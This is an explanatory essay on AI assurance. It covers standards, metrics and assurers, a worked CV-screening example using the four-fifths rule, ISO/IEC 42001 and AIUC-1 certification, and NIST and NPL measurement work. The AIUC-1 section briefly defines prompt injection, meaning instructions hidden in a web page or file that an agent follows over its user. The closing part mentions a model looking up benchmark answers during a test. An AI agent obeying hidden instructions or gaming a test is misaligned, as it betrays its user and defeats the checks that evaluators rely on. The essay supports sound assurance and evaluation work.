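# The three components of an AI assurance ecosystem: standards, assessment tools and metrics, and qualified assurers

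## What AI assurance is and what its three components do

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. A hospital choosing software that reads X-rays needs it, and so does a regulator investigating a bank's lending model or a jobseeker rejected by an AI system. None of them can easily inspect the system, and the people who can usually built it or sell it, so they have reasons to present it favourably. An assurer is a person or organisation that examines the system and reports the findings to people who cannot examine it themselves.

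AI assurance aims for justified trust, meaning trust that rests on evidence others can check. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government body for data and AI policy, explained this idea in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). People who trust a system that does not deserve it run risks they have not noticed, while people who distrust a sound system lose its benefits. Assurance therefore has to find out whether a system is trustworthy (an information problem) and give users the evidence in a form they can understand and act on (a communication problem).

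### Where the idea came from

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. Investors cannot go through a company's ledgers, so an outside accountant examines them and publishes an opinion on the accounts. The CDEI took its list of five things an assurance engagement needs from accountancy. The first is three parties: the one responsible for what is examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. The other four are a subject matter that the practitioner can identify and measure, suitable criteria to measure it against, enough relevant evidence, and a stated conclusion. Cyber security and quality management had adopted similar arrangements before the CDEI proposed one for AI.

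AI assurance also has roots in product testing. In the short version of its roadmap, the CDEI compared the assurance it wanted for AI with "kitemarking", after the British mark that manufacturers may put on goods that have passed a test. Resaro, a company that sells AI testing, prefers the example of cars in *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a 2026 report. A car buyer expects to learn the stopping distance and crash-test rating from someone with no stake in the sale. The buyer of an AI system typically gets a benchmark score, a mark on a fixed set of test tasks, which the vendor obtained under controlled conditions and which may not apply to the whole product. Resaro acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. Stopping distance means the same thing for every car, whereas fairness may concern biased language in a chatbot, error rates across groups of people in a camera system,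 and equal opportunity in a hiring tool.

The CDEI's roadmap, which it described as the first publication of its kind, set out six areas for work: demand for assurance, the market that supplies it, standards, professional skills, regulation, and the role of independent researchers. The motive was partly commercial, as the CDEI hoped that AI assurance would grow like British cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The British government published introductory guidance in 2024 and a roadmap on third-party assurers in 2025.

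### The three-part account

According to the Partnership on AI's paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, assurance at its most basic requires three components: standards, assessment tools and metrics, and qualified assurers. The Partnership is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, presented the paper at the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Ensuring Safe AI*, 2026).

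Norms, frameworks and standards supply the criteria, or stated expectations, that an assurer judges a system against. Some are law, and others are only shared ideas of good practice. In the narrower sense, a standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised or private body, that sets criteria or methods.

Processes, tools and metrics are the means of assessment. A metric is a quantity computed from test results or records and used as evidence about a property such as fairness or reliability. The Partnership adds that the same tools can be used for more open-ended evaluation, in which researchers study what a system can do or how it has affected people since its release, without a fixed criterion.

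Assurers are the experts with the skills and resources to carry out AI assurance. They may sell their services, or they may be independent researchers from universities, civil society or elsewhere.

The Partnership treats these three components as the core of a larger ecosystem, since assurers also need money, access to systems and documents, and ways to share what they learn. It published the paper jointly with Resaro. The working group that guides the project includes staff from Microsoft, Adobe and Mastercard, assurance firms such as Eticas and Credo AI, civil society bodies, and the British government. Their agreement that the world needs more assurance is weak evidence that it does. The division into three parts is easier to judge because anyone can apply it to a case.

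### A hiring tool and the four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen CVs. A thousand men and five hundred women apply, and the tool selects some of them for interview.

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |

The metric is the lower rate divided by the higher rate, 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which means women are three-quarters as likely as men to get through.

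The criterion comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly and which are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the four-fifths rule in these guidelines, the agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure works against a particular race, sex or ethnic group, when that group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The tool's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.80, but it would have met the rule if it had selected 160 women instead of 150.

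An inquiry begins when a selection procedure falls short of the threshold. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, which means producing evidence that it relates to job performance. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how that law may apply to adverse impact from selection tools that use AI.

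If an outside auditor does this assessment, it has all five of the accountants' elements. The employer is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and applicants and regulators are the users. The subject matter is the tool's selections, the criterion is the four-fifths rule, the evidence is the applicant records, and the conclusion is that the tool does not meet the rule.

### Taking the components away

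Without the criterion, there is no way to tell whether 0.75 is a pass or a fail. One reader may find it alarming and another may think it quite good, and neither is mistaken. Worse, the employer can pick the threshold after seeing the result, and at 0.70 the same tool passes. For this reason Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, recommends in *Assessing AI* (2025) that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) makes the general point that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Besides the threshold, a criterion specifies which groups to compare and what counts as selection.

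A criterion also needs someone's authority behind it, and the four-fifths rule is losing that authority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face claims over adverse impact. But the EEOC has moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that this would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone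 to the White House for review. An assurer can still calculate the ratio, but may no longer be able to tell the employer who expects 0.80 and what follows from missing it.

Data errors can change the result even when the rule stays the same. If 32 of the 350 rejected applications from women were duplicates, removing them would leave 150 selections out of 468, a rate of about 0.32. The ratio would then be just over 0.80, and the tool would pass. An error in about two per cent of the records would have reversed the conclusion. Using the wrong metric can also mislead. In the original data, the rejection rates are 0.60 for men and 0.70 for women, a ratio of 0.86. This is above 0.80, but it doesn't show that the tool passes, because the rule applies to selection rates.

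Even the right ratio from clean records needs interpretation. If 20 men and 10 women had applied, and the tool had picked eight men and three women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but picking one more woman would have made the two rates equal. Under the Guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact where the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and the agencies may then look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere. Conversely, a ratio above the threshold may still amount to adverse impact if the gap is statistically significant and matters in practice. With 10,000 male applicants selected at a rate of 0.40 and 5,000 female applicants at 0.34, the ratio is 0.85, but the gap is about seven times its standard error, the usual yardstick for chance variation. In the original example the gap is nearly four times its standard error,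 so chance is a poor explanation.

An assurer is needed because applicants cannot check the vendor's calculation themselves. If the vendor announces a ratio of 0.80 after removing 32 duplicates, it may be reporting honestly, but an applicant cannot tell whether those were real duplicates or rejected women deleted to raise the ratio. An outsider with access to the records could find out, if they knew how to recognise a duplicate and had no stake in the result.

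An assurer can be competent but not independent, or the reverse. A researcher with no tie to the vendor may still mistake a chance result among thirty applicants for discrimination, and a skilled consultant who hopes for next year's contract may give the duplicates more weight than they deserve. The Partnership on AI addressed this problem in its second report of 2026, on trust in assurers, and asked policymakers to prioritize a framework of skills and competencies for assurers.

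### What the criterion leaves out

An assurer can apply the four-fifths rule correctly and still miss discrimination based on age or disability. The Guidelines cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and under them employers should keep records of impact by sex and by race or ethnic group. They do not extend to duties under the separate statutes on age and disability. A tool that marks down every applicant with a two-year work gap due to illness could therefore meet the rule.

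The rule also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. The Guidelines encourage employers to use valid procedures but require no validity study where there is no adverse impact. A tool that chose CVs at random would, over many applicants, select men and women at the same rate, so the rule would give no reason to check whether the people it chose could do the job.

Under what they call the "bottom line", the agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually take no action on its individual parts. Suppose the employer interviews the 550 people the tool selected and hires 40 men and 18 women. The overall hiring rates are 0.040 for men and 0.036 for women, a ratio of 0.90, so the agencies would usually not pursue the screening tool, even though it turned away women at a higher rate than men. There are exceptions, such as when a procedure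 helps to prolong the effects of earlier discrimination. An assurer who measures only the tool and one who measures only the hiring can therefore both be right while reaching opposite conclusions about the same employer.

Open-ended evaluation is useful here. A researcher might give the tool pairs of invented CVs that differ in one detail, such as that gap for illness, and see how the ranking changes. No criterion guides the search, and the researcher may find a problem that nobody had thought to write a rule about. Bogen places assessments on a scale from broad exploration of possible harms to specific tests against a defined metric or requirement. She thinks specific tests are better at forcing action, because a missed threshold can lead to a repair or keep a product off the market, but she warns against neglecting broader inquiry to pursue them.

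### Words that people confuse

Bogen also found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that this leads to mismatched expectations. People are unlikely to agree on usage soon. The definitions below preserve the important distinctions.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any test or study of what a system does, with or without a criterion | A researcher sends in invented CVs and compares the rankings |
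| Audit | A structured assessment against criteria that ends in a reported conclusion | An auditor compares 0.75 with 0.80 and reports the shortfall |
| Assurance | The whole work of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness | The tests, the audit, and the report to applicants and regulators |
| Certification | A third party's written statement that a system, process, person or organisation meets a standard | A certifier gives the vendor a certificate |
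| Accreditation | A recognised authority's confirmation that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial | The authority examines the certifier and never looks at the tool |

"Audit" can mean different things. The CDEI distinguishes a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, from a compliance audit, which reviews whether a company follows its own policies and outside rules. An employer could pass a compliance audit for keeping complete applicant records even if those records yield a ratio of 0.75.

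A first party assesses its own system, as the vendor does when its engineers compute the ratio. A second party is a customer checking a supplier. A third party neither makes nor uses the system, but it is not necessarily independent. Bogen judges independence by whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor may examine, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the answer reaches the public. An outside firm whose contract gives the vendor all three powers is a third party with little independence. First-party assessment is still useful because direct access lets staff find and fix faults early, and the Partnership on AI asks policymakers to recognise internal as well as external assurance.

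It also matters whether the assurer assesses a model alone or the whole deployed system. The CV tool may contain a language model from another company, and the employer can learn little from that model's benchmark score about who will get an interview. The deployed system also includes the employer's instructions, the mix of applicants and the cut-off score. If a second employer ran the same model with a lower cut-off and selected 700 of 1,000 men and 310 of 500 women, the ratio would be 0.89, and the model that failed at one firm would pass at the other. The Partnership holds that assurance is most critical at the system level.

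An assurer may also assess the organisation against a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how the organisation runs its AI processes, not how any one product performs. Each of the three assessments can be sound, but applying evidence from one to another requires further argument. A vendor that advertises its AI as "certified" may be referring to any of them.

### Four views and three disputes

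People who accept the three-part account disagree about where the effort should go. Some want to settle standards first, and argue that results can't be compared when assurers use different criteria. Others want better metrics, and say a standard is of little use if its metrics don't capture the property people care about. Those who focus on the assurers disagree about who should do the work. Some want a qualified profession that sells its services, as accountants do. Their critics doubt that a firm will report bad news about a client who pays it, and have more trust in researchers who have no paying client.

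These views conflict on three questions. The oldest is whether assessment can begin before standards are settled, as it did in New York City, where a law on hiring tools requires employers to publish ratios like the one above but sets no pass mark. The second is whether tests and metrics support the conclusions people draw from them, such as when a ratio of selection rates is used to claim that a tool is fair. The third is whether one assurer can see as much as a developer's own staff and still speak as freely as an outsider.

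## The case for settling standards first

Standards bodies, accreditors and certifiers want to settle the criteria before anything else. They argue that without shared criteria, an assurer has to invent them for each client, and outsiders then cannot tell how far to trust the conclusion. Many working assurers make the same complaint.

### When each client helps to define "good"

Fathom's July 2026 article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on interviews with people who assess AI for a living. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says of her work with clients, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." She gives the example of an automotive client that worries its AI system will distract drivers. No benchmark covers that risk, so her team has to devise a test.

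A test made this way gives the client a say in the criteria and leaves buyers unable to compare products, though it may suit the product very well. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West", because no standard defines sufficient testing or a sufficient safety metric. An employer choosing between two CV tools, for example, might learn from one vendor's assurer that its tool selected women at 0.85 times the rate of men, and from the other's that its tool rejected 6 per cent of well-qualified applicants. Even if both figures are correct, the employer can't tell which tool is fairer.

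Clients can also shop for the easiest test, which can mislead the public even if every assurer is honest. Suppose each assurer designs its own test, a poor tool has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one of them, and the results are independent. A vendor that hires five assurers will get at least one pass with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. It can publish that report and withhold the failures. Under a standard with a fixed method and threshold, the five assurers should reach the same result, so the vendor would gain little by hiring more of them.

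Accountants, who are used to working from agreed rules, face the same difficulty with AI. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* warns that without a comprehensive framework, it can be hard to decide which criteria to track and measure.

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), published by the British government's CDEI, separated compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it could do. Risk assurance can rely on the assessor's judgement, but compliance assurance needs standards at four levels: for the system's performance or safety, for certifying it, for what an audit measures and reports, and for the competence of the people who provide the service. The CDEI called the lack of accepted standards the main barrier to compliance assurance and doubted that the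 international committees were concentrating on standards clear enough to measure anything against.

Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, and the people it interviewed sell evaluations, audits or certification, a market that agreed standards would probably enlarge. Still, Chowdhury and Brown are admitting a weakness in their own product, which makes their account more credible. Chowdhury wants a standard to state the goals an evaluation should meet rather than prescribe a fixed test, because the same product may need a different assessment if it is sold to children instead of adults. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for standards, because leaving more to context gives the assurer and the client more room to define "good" between themselves again.

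### From a committee draft to a certificate

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it through a joint subcommittee on AI. The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the text and then comment and vote on it. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO defines consensus as no important party keeping up its opposition on a substantial issue, which does not require unanimity.

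Setting standards takes time. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and its companion for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, nineteen months later. Even after releasing the companion's final draft in February 2025, ISO did not publish the standard until July (ISO, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up an AI management system, which KPMG (2025) describes as a structured set of policies, processes and controls that govern how the organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. According to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, the standard has ten clauses and four annexes. The first three clauses cover scope and terms, and the other seven contain the requirements. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of what the vendor of the CV tool might show an auditor.

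| Clause | What the organisation must do | Evidence from the CV tool's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its own role and who has a stake in its AI | A list that includes employers, applicants and regulators |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | A named manager who answers for the tool |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and plan how to treat them | An entry for the risk that the tool disadvantages women |
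| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Training records for the engineers |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls | An impact assessment for the latest version |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and review the findings | Monthly selection rates and minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A record of what the vendor did about the ratio of 0.75 |

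Annex A adds a list of 38 controls. The organisation decides which of them it needs and must justify leaving out the rest.

Certifiers have their own standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for AI, covering conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, access to the client's documents, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. The British Standards Institution (BSI) explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that the standard sets specific competence criteria for each auditing role because this certification market is new. A binding annex covers how much time an audit should take, and another annex gives worked examples. A certifier that spends two days at a company can charge less than one that spends six, but will probably find less. Common rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers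 to win clients by offering shorter, less thorough audits.

Next, a national body accredits the certifier. ISO takes no part in this. CEPA, an American think tank, says that ISO neither inspects companies nor awards certificates, and that private certification bodies conduct the audits. Accreditors include the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and, in the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB publishes the names of certifiers that have applied and invites comments on them. One is ARES International Certification, a Taiwanese firm that applied in November 2025 for accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

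Supporters of this system think accreditation solves the problem of assurers depending on their clients for money. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors oversee certifiers to make sure everyone follows the rules. Accreditors also charge fees, as ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page shows, so the same suspicion could apply to them. But they have less reason to compete by being lenient. European Union law, for instance, lets each member state appoint only one national accreditor and forbids it to make a profit.

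The accredited certifier can now audit the company. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents to judge whether it is ready. In stage two, they use interviews, records and observation to check that the company does what its documents describe. If they find a serious failure to meet a requirement, the company has to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years and carries out a fuller renewal audit in the third.

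AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate was evidence only about the four services it covered, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.

AWS obtained this certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Canada's national accreditor accredited its first certifier against a draft of the standard and later moved that certifier to the published version, according to the members' news of the International Accreditation Forum (2025), then the worldwide association of accreditors. Even the institutions that argue for settling standards first began to certify before their own rules for certifiers were final.

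### How many certificates there are

There is no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Certifiers are supposed to use the CertSearch database under the rules of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), but *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, published by Germany's national accreditor, DAkkS, states that DAkkS will not hold certifiers in Germany to this rule. It adds that even uploading certificates voluntarily may be inadmissible under accreditation law. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on its *Global Growth* page, which refers readers to a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

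The number of accredited certifiers is growing, although the evidence comes mainly from the certifiers' own announcements. Canada had one accredited certifier in September 2025 and more applicants waiting. DQS (2026), a German certifier, received ANAB's accreditation in February 2026. In March, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first to hold accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA. By July, Bureau Veritas was advertising accreditation from Italy's Accredia (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026).

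BSI, a seller in this market, says that global demand is growing rapidly. Jacob Pratt of the Partnership on AI reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that demand for external assurance in the wider market is low, and that 52 per cent of attendees at a workshop in Glasgow named this among the biggest gaps in the ecosystem. Both accounts could be true, since a company may want a certificate to show its customers without wanting an outsider to test its product.

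### AIUC-1 and the faster private route

In 2025, a start-up published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Pratt reports that ISO's formal work on guidance for agents is still at an early planning stage.

Its author is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures businesses against damage done by AI agents. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company launched publicly that July with $15 million from investors. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led the round, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took part.

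AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most organisations complete the process in four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Joe Sigman (2026) of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. AIUC first compares the company's safeguards with the standard and helps it to fill the gaps. It then attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. AIUC also looks for leaked data, false statements and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that the technical stage for an agent platform it had built involved more than 900 tests.

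The market has taken up AIUC-1 quickly. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cyber security, added the certification to its STAR registry to help buyers identify certified providers. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their joint product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

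The joint product pairs AIUC-1 and its quarterly retests with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A licensed accountant carries out the SOC 2 examination under the AICPA's rules. A podcast from the Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes this family of examinations as an evaluation of the controls that service companies, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, have over customer data. The accountant reports whether the controls suit their purpose and work effectively. AIUC-1 covers the risks specific to agents, which SOC 2 does not. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reported that the AICPA would take comments on revised SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027.

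| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | National standards bodies, through ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A service company's controls over customer data | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who assesses | A certification body | A licensed accountant | AIUC runs the tests, and an audit firm reviews the other evidence |
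| Who approves the assessor | A national accreditor | State licensing boards | AIUC |
| How often | Yearly surveillance, renewal every three years | Usually yearly | Quarterly tests, yearly audit |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cyber security executive, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them, which adds to the concern. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems, because they would be judging their own advice.

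AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. The argument has some merit, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC passes to other insurers. The incentive also applies only to harm that leads to a claim. A jobseeker may never find out that a certified agent wrongly rejected them, in which case AIUC would lose nothing.

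Other participants also have mixed interests. KPMG holds an AIUC-1 certificate and belongs to the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard. Vendors pay the firms that audit them, and Sensiba, one of those firms, lists BDO and Grant Thornton as fellow AIUC-1 auditors. The ISO route doesn't fully separate these roles either. BSI, Britain's national standards body, helps write ISO standards, sells copies of them, and certifies companies against them. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that it now sells part of the AIUC-1 audit as well. The important difference is that three outside accreditors examine BSI's ISO/IEC 42001 work, whereas no outside accreditor oversees AIUC.

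Producing standards quickly has not stopped vendors from shopping for lenient assessments. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. It also chooses the auditor. Shared criteria prevent a client from choosing the easiest test, but the client can still look for the easiest auditor. SOC 2 has had shared criteria for more than a decade, yet speakers on the accountants' own podcast complain of technology vendors that promise "fast and easy" reports.

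### A certified company with an unsafe product

Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 object that it certifies how a company manages risk but provides no direct evidence that the company's products are safe. Zeltser raises this objection for AI agents, arguing that the standard covers the management system and not the agent's behaviour.

The CV tool's vendor may have a policy, a responsible manager, a risk register and monthly figures, all in good order, while the tool still selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men. Under clause 6, the organisation sets its own risk criteria. If the vendor decides to tolerate any ratio above 0.70, an auditor can ask how it reached that figure and whether it considered the law, but the standard sets no threshold that the auditor could use to overrule it. An employer who took the resulting certificate as proof that the tool is fair would be mistaken, even though the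 certificate would be accurate.

Defenders reply that processes outlast product versions. A test result applies only to the version the assurer tested, and a vendor may replace the underlying model a month later. Fathom similarly argues that any AI system that passed last month may behave differently today. A company with a working management system would test each new version, notice that the ratio had fallen and respond. Without such a system, a product certificate could be out of date within weeks.

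This is a good reason to want both kinds of evidence, but it does not make one a substitute for the other. The argument also depends on certified companies catching faults more often than uncertified ones, and the standard is too new for a good test of that. ISO/IEC 42001 was less than three years old in November 2026, so no certificate had run its full term. Pratt reports that participants in the Glasgow summit did favour process standards, because rigid rules may become obsolete as the technology changes. They meant standards for conducting a rigorous evaluation, though, not for running a company. They also thought that such standards would need trusted assurers with the authority to give an expert judgement.

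Some companies already have both kinds of certificate. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reported that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents for audit work, added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report. Zeltser advises buyers to look for AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 together, but warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society, so even a standard aimed at the product may partly certify paperwork. He suggests asking the vendor which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and requesting the results of the latest quarterly test.

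Defenders also answer that product standards are coming. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for them by letting schemes that certify AI products reuse evidence from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of repeating tests. European committees are drafting harmonised standards to support the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself establish compliance with that law, as DQS tells its customers.

Several international documents on testing AI already exist. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes ways to measure bias in AI systems, and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) surveys methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well the networks keep performing when their inputs change. Both are technical reports, which inform readers but contain no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) specifies how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes, such as "interview" and "reject".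 ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a full standard, covers mathematical methods for proving that a network is robust within stated limits. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies established software testing practice to AI. Groups outside the standards bodies, such as the industry consortium MLCommons, also publish shared benchmarks.

The international documents mostly standardise methods without setting a pass mark. If every assurer of CV-screening tools followed them, an employer could compare different vendors' figures, but would still need a threshold such as the four-fifths rule to judge whether a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 is good enough.

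## The case for better measurement first

A standard can require an AI system to be robust or fair, but the requirement has little effect until assurers can measure those properties consistently. Qualified assurers do not solve this problem, because even a well-trained assurer will get wrong results from faulty tools. National measurement institutes and evaluation scientists therefore want to improve assessment tools and metrics first.

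In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many people who evaluate AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. All three work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their example is a claim that a model can reason mathematically, based on a benchmark that measured only how accurately it answered a set of maths problems. Whether the benchmark supports the claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure.

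Poor measurement can also keep good products from being approved. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and better ones would reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a regulator tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent. If a test can be wrong by 0.8 percentage points, the regulator can safely approve only systems with a measured failure rate of 0.2 per cent or less. With a test accurate to 0.1 points, it could approve systems with a measured rate of up to 0.9 per cent.

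Supporters of this view take physical measurement as their model. A country's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement, maintains its reference standards. A shopkeeper's scales are traceable to those standards through a chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty. Britain's institute is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes similar work for AI, such as supplying reference data sets and methods for quantifying uncertainty.

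The comparison works best where there is a fact to check the system against. NPL has worked on AI that looks for disease in mammograms and AI that classifies pollen. A biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer, and an expert with a microscope can identify a grain of pollen, but there is no comparable reference for checking whether a system is fair.

### What NPL and NIST have done

On 29 January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of public funding, according to UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026). According to the contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the British government's procurement site, the Centre's tasks are to speed up the creation of new testing tools, research performance measures for highly capable AI systems, help companies validate assurance products, and share knowledge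 across the sector.

The Centre is still at an early stage. In September it asked companies, regulators and researchers about gaps in testing, partly to decide which problems to tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, urged anyone whose decision depends on something they cannot test to explain what evidence they lack. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists a talk at the 10 November event on moving "from frameworks to protocols", which means from general principles to instructions for taking a particular measurement.

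NIST has published more. In January 2026 it released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software both runs the tests and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A report on the statistics of benchmarks followed in February. In August the agency published a draft called NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

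The dispute is over when to write standards and how much a committee can usefully specify before the methods work. Measurement scientists do not oppose standards, and NIST has also outlined a proposed standard on testing and evaluating AI, which it intends to fit with the ISO/IEC documents.

### How to make a metric

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know whether its chatbot gives safe advice about medicines. Turning "safe" into a number takes six steps, and each requires a judgement that a reader cannot see in the final figure.

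An evaluator starts by naming the property to be measured. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and acknowledge what they leave out. For a pharmacy's chatbot, "safe" could mean that it never recommends a dangerous dose, that it warns about drugs that interact badly, or that it sends people with chest pain to hospital. If the pharmacy chooses the first, it has judged that overdoses matter most, and a customer with chest pain might disagree with that judgment.

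The property then needs an observable sign, such as an answer that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label. This is easy to check, but a chatbot that refused every question would never show the sign and would be useless. NIST (2025) faced a similar problem in a pilot study of chatbots that discussed television series, planned meals and gave travel advice. It counted a violation when a chatbot released prohibited information or withheld information it was allowed to give. The pharmacy could do the same, but it would have to decide whether a needless refusal is as bad as recommending too high a dose.

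Next, the evaluator collects test questions, ideally a random sample of what customers will ask. Before launch there are no such questions, so the evaluator might use records of what people have asked pharmacists by telephone. The evaluator then has to guess how closely those callers resemble people who type, misspell drug names and leave out their age. The questions should not have appeared in the model's training data, because the model could then score well from memory. For this reason, NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests volunteers' models on data it keeps hidden. A model with internet access during a test may also look up the answers, as ExecutiveGov noted in its account of NIST's January draft.

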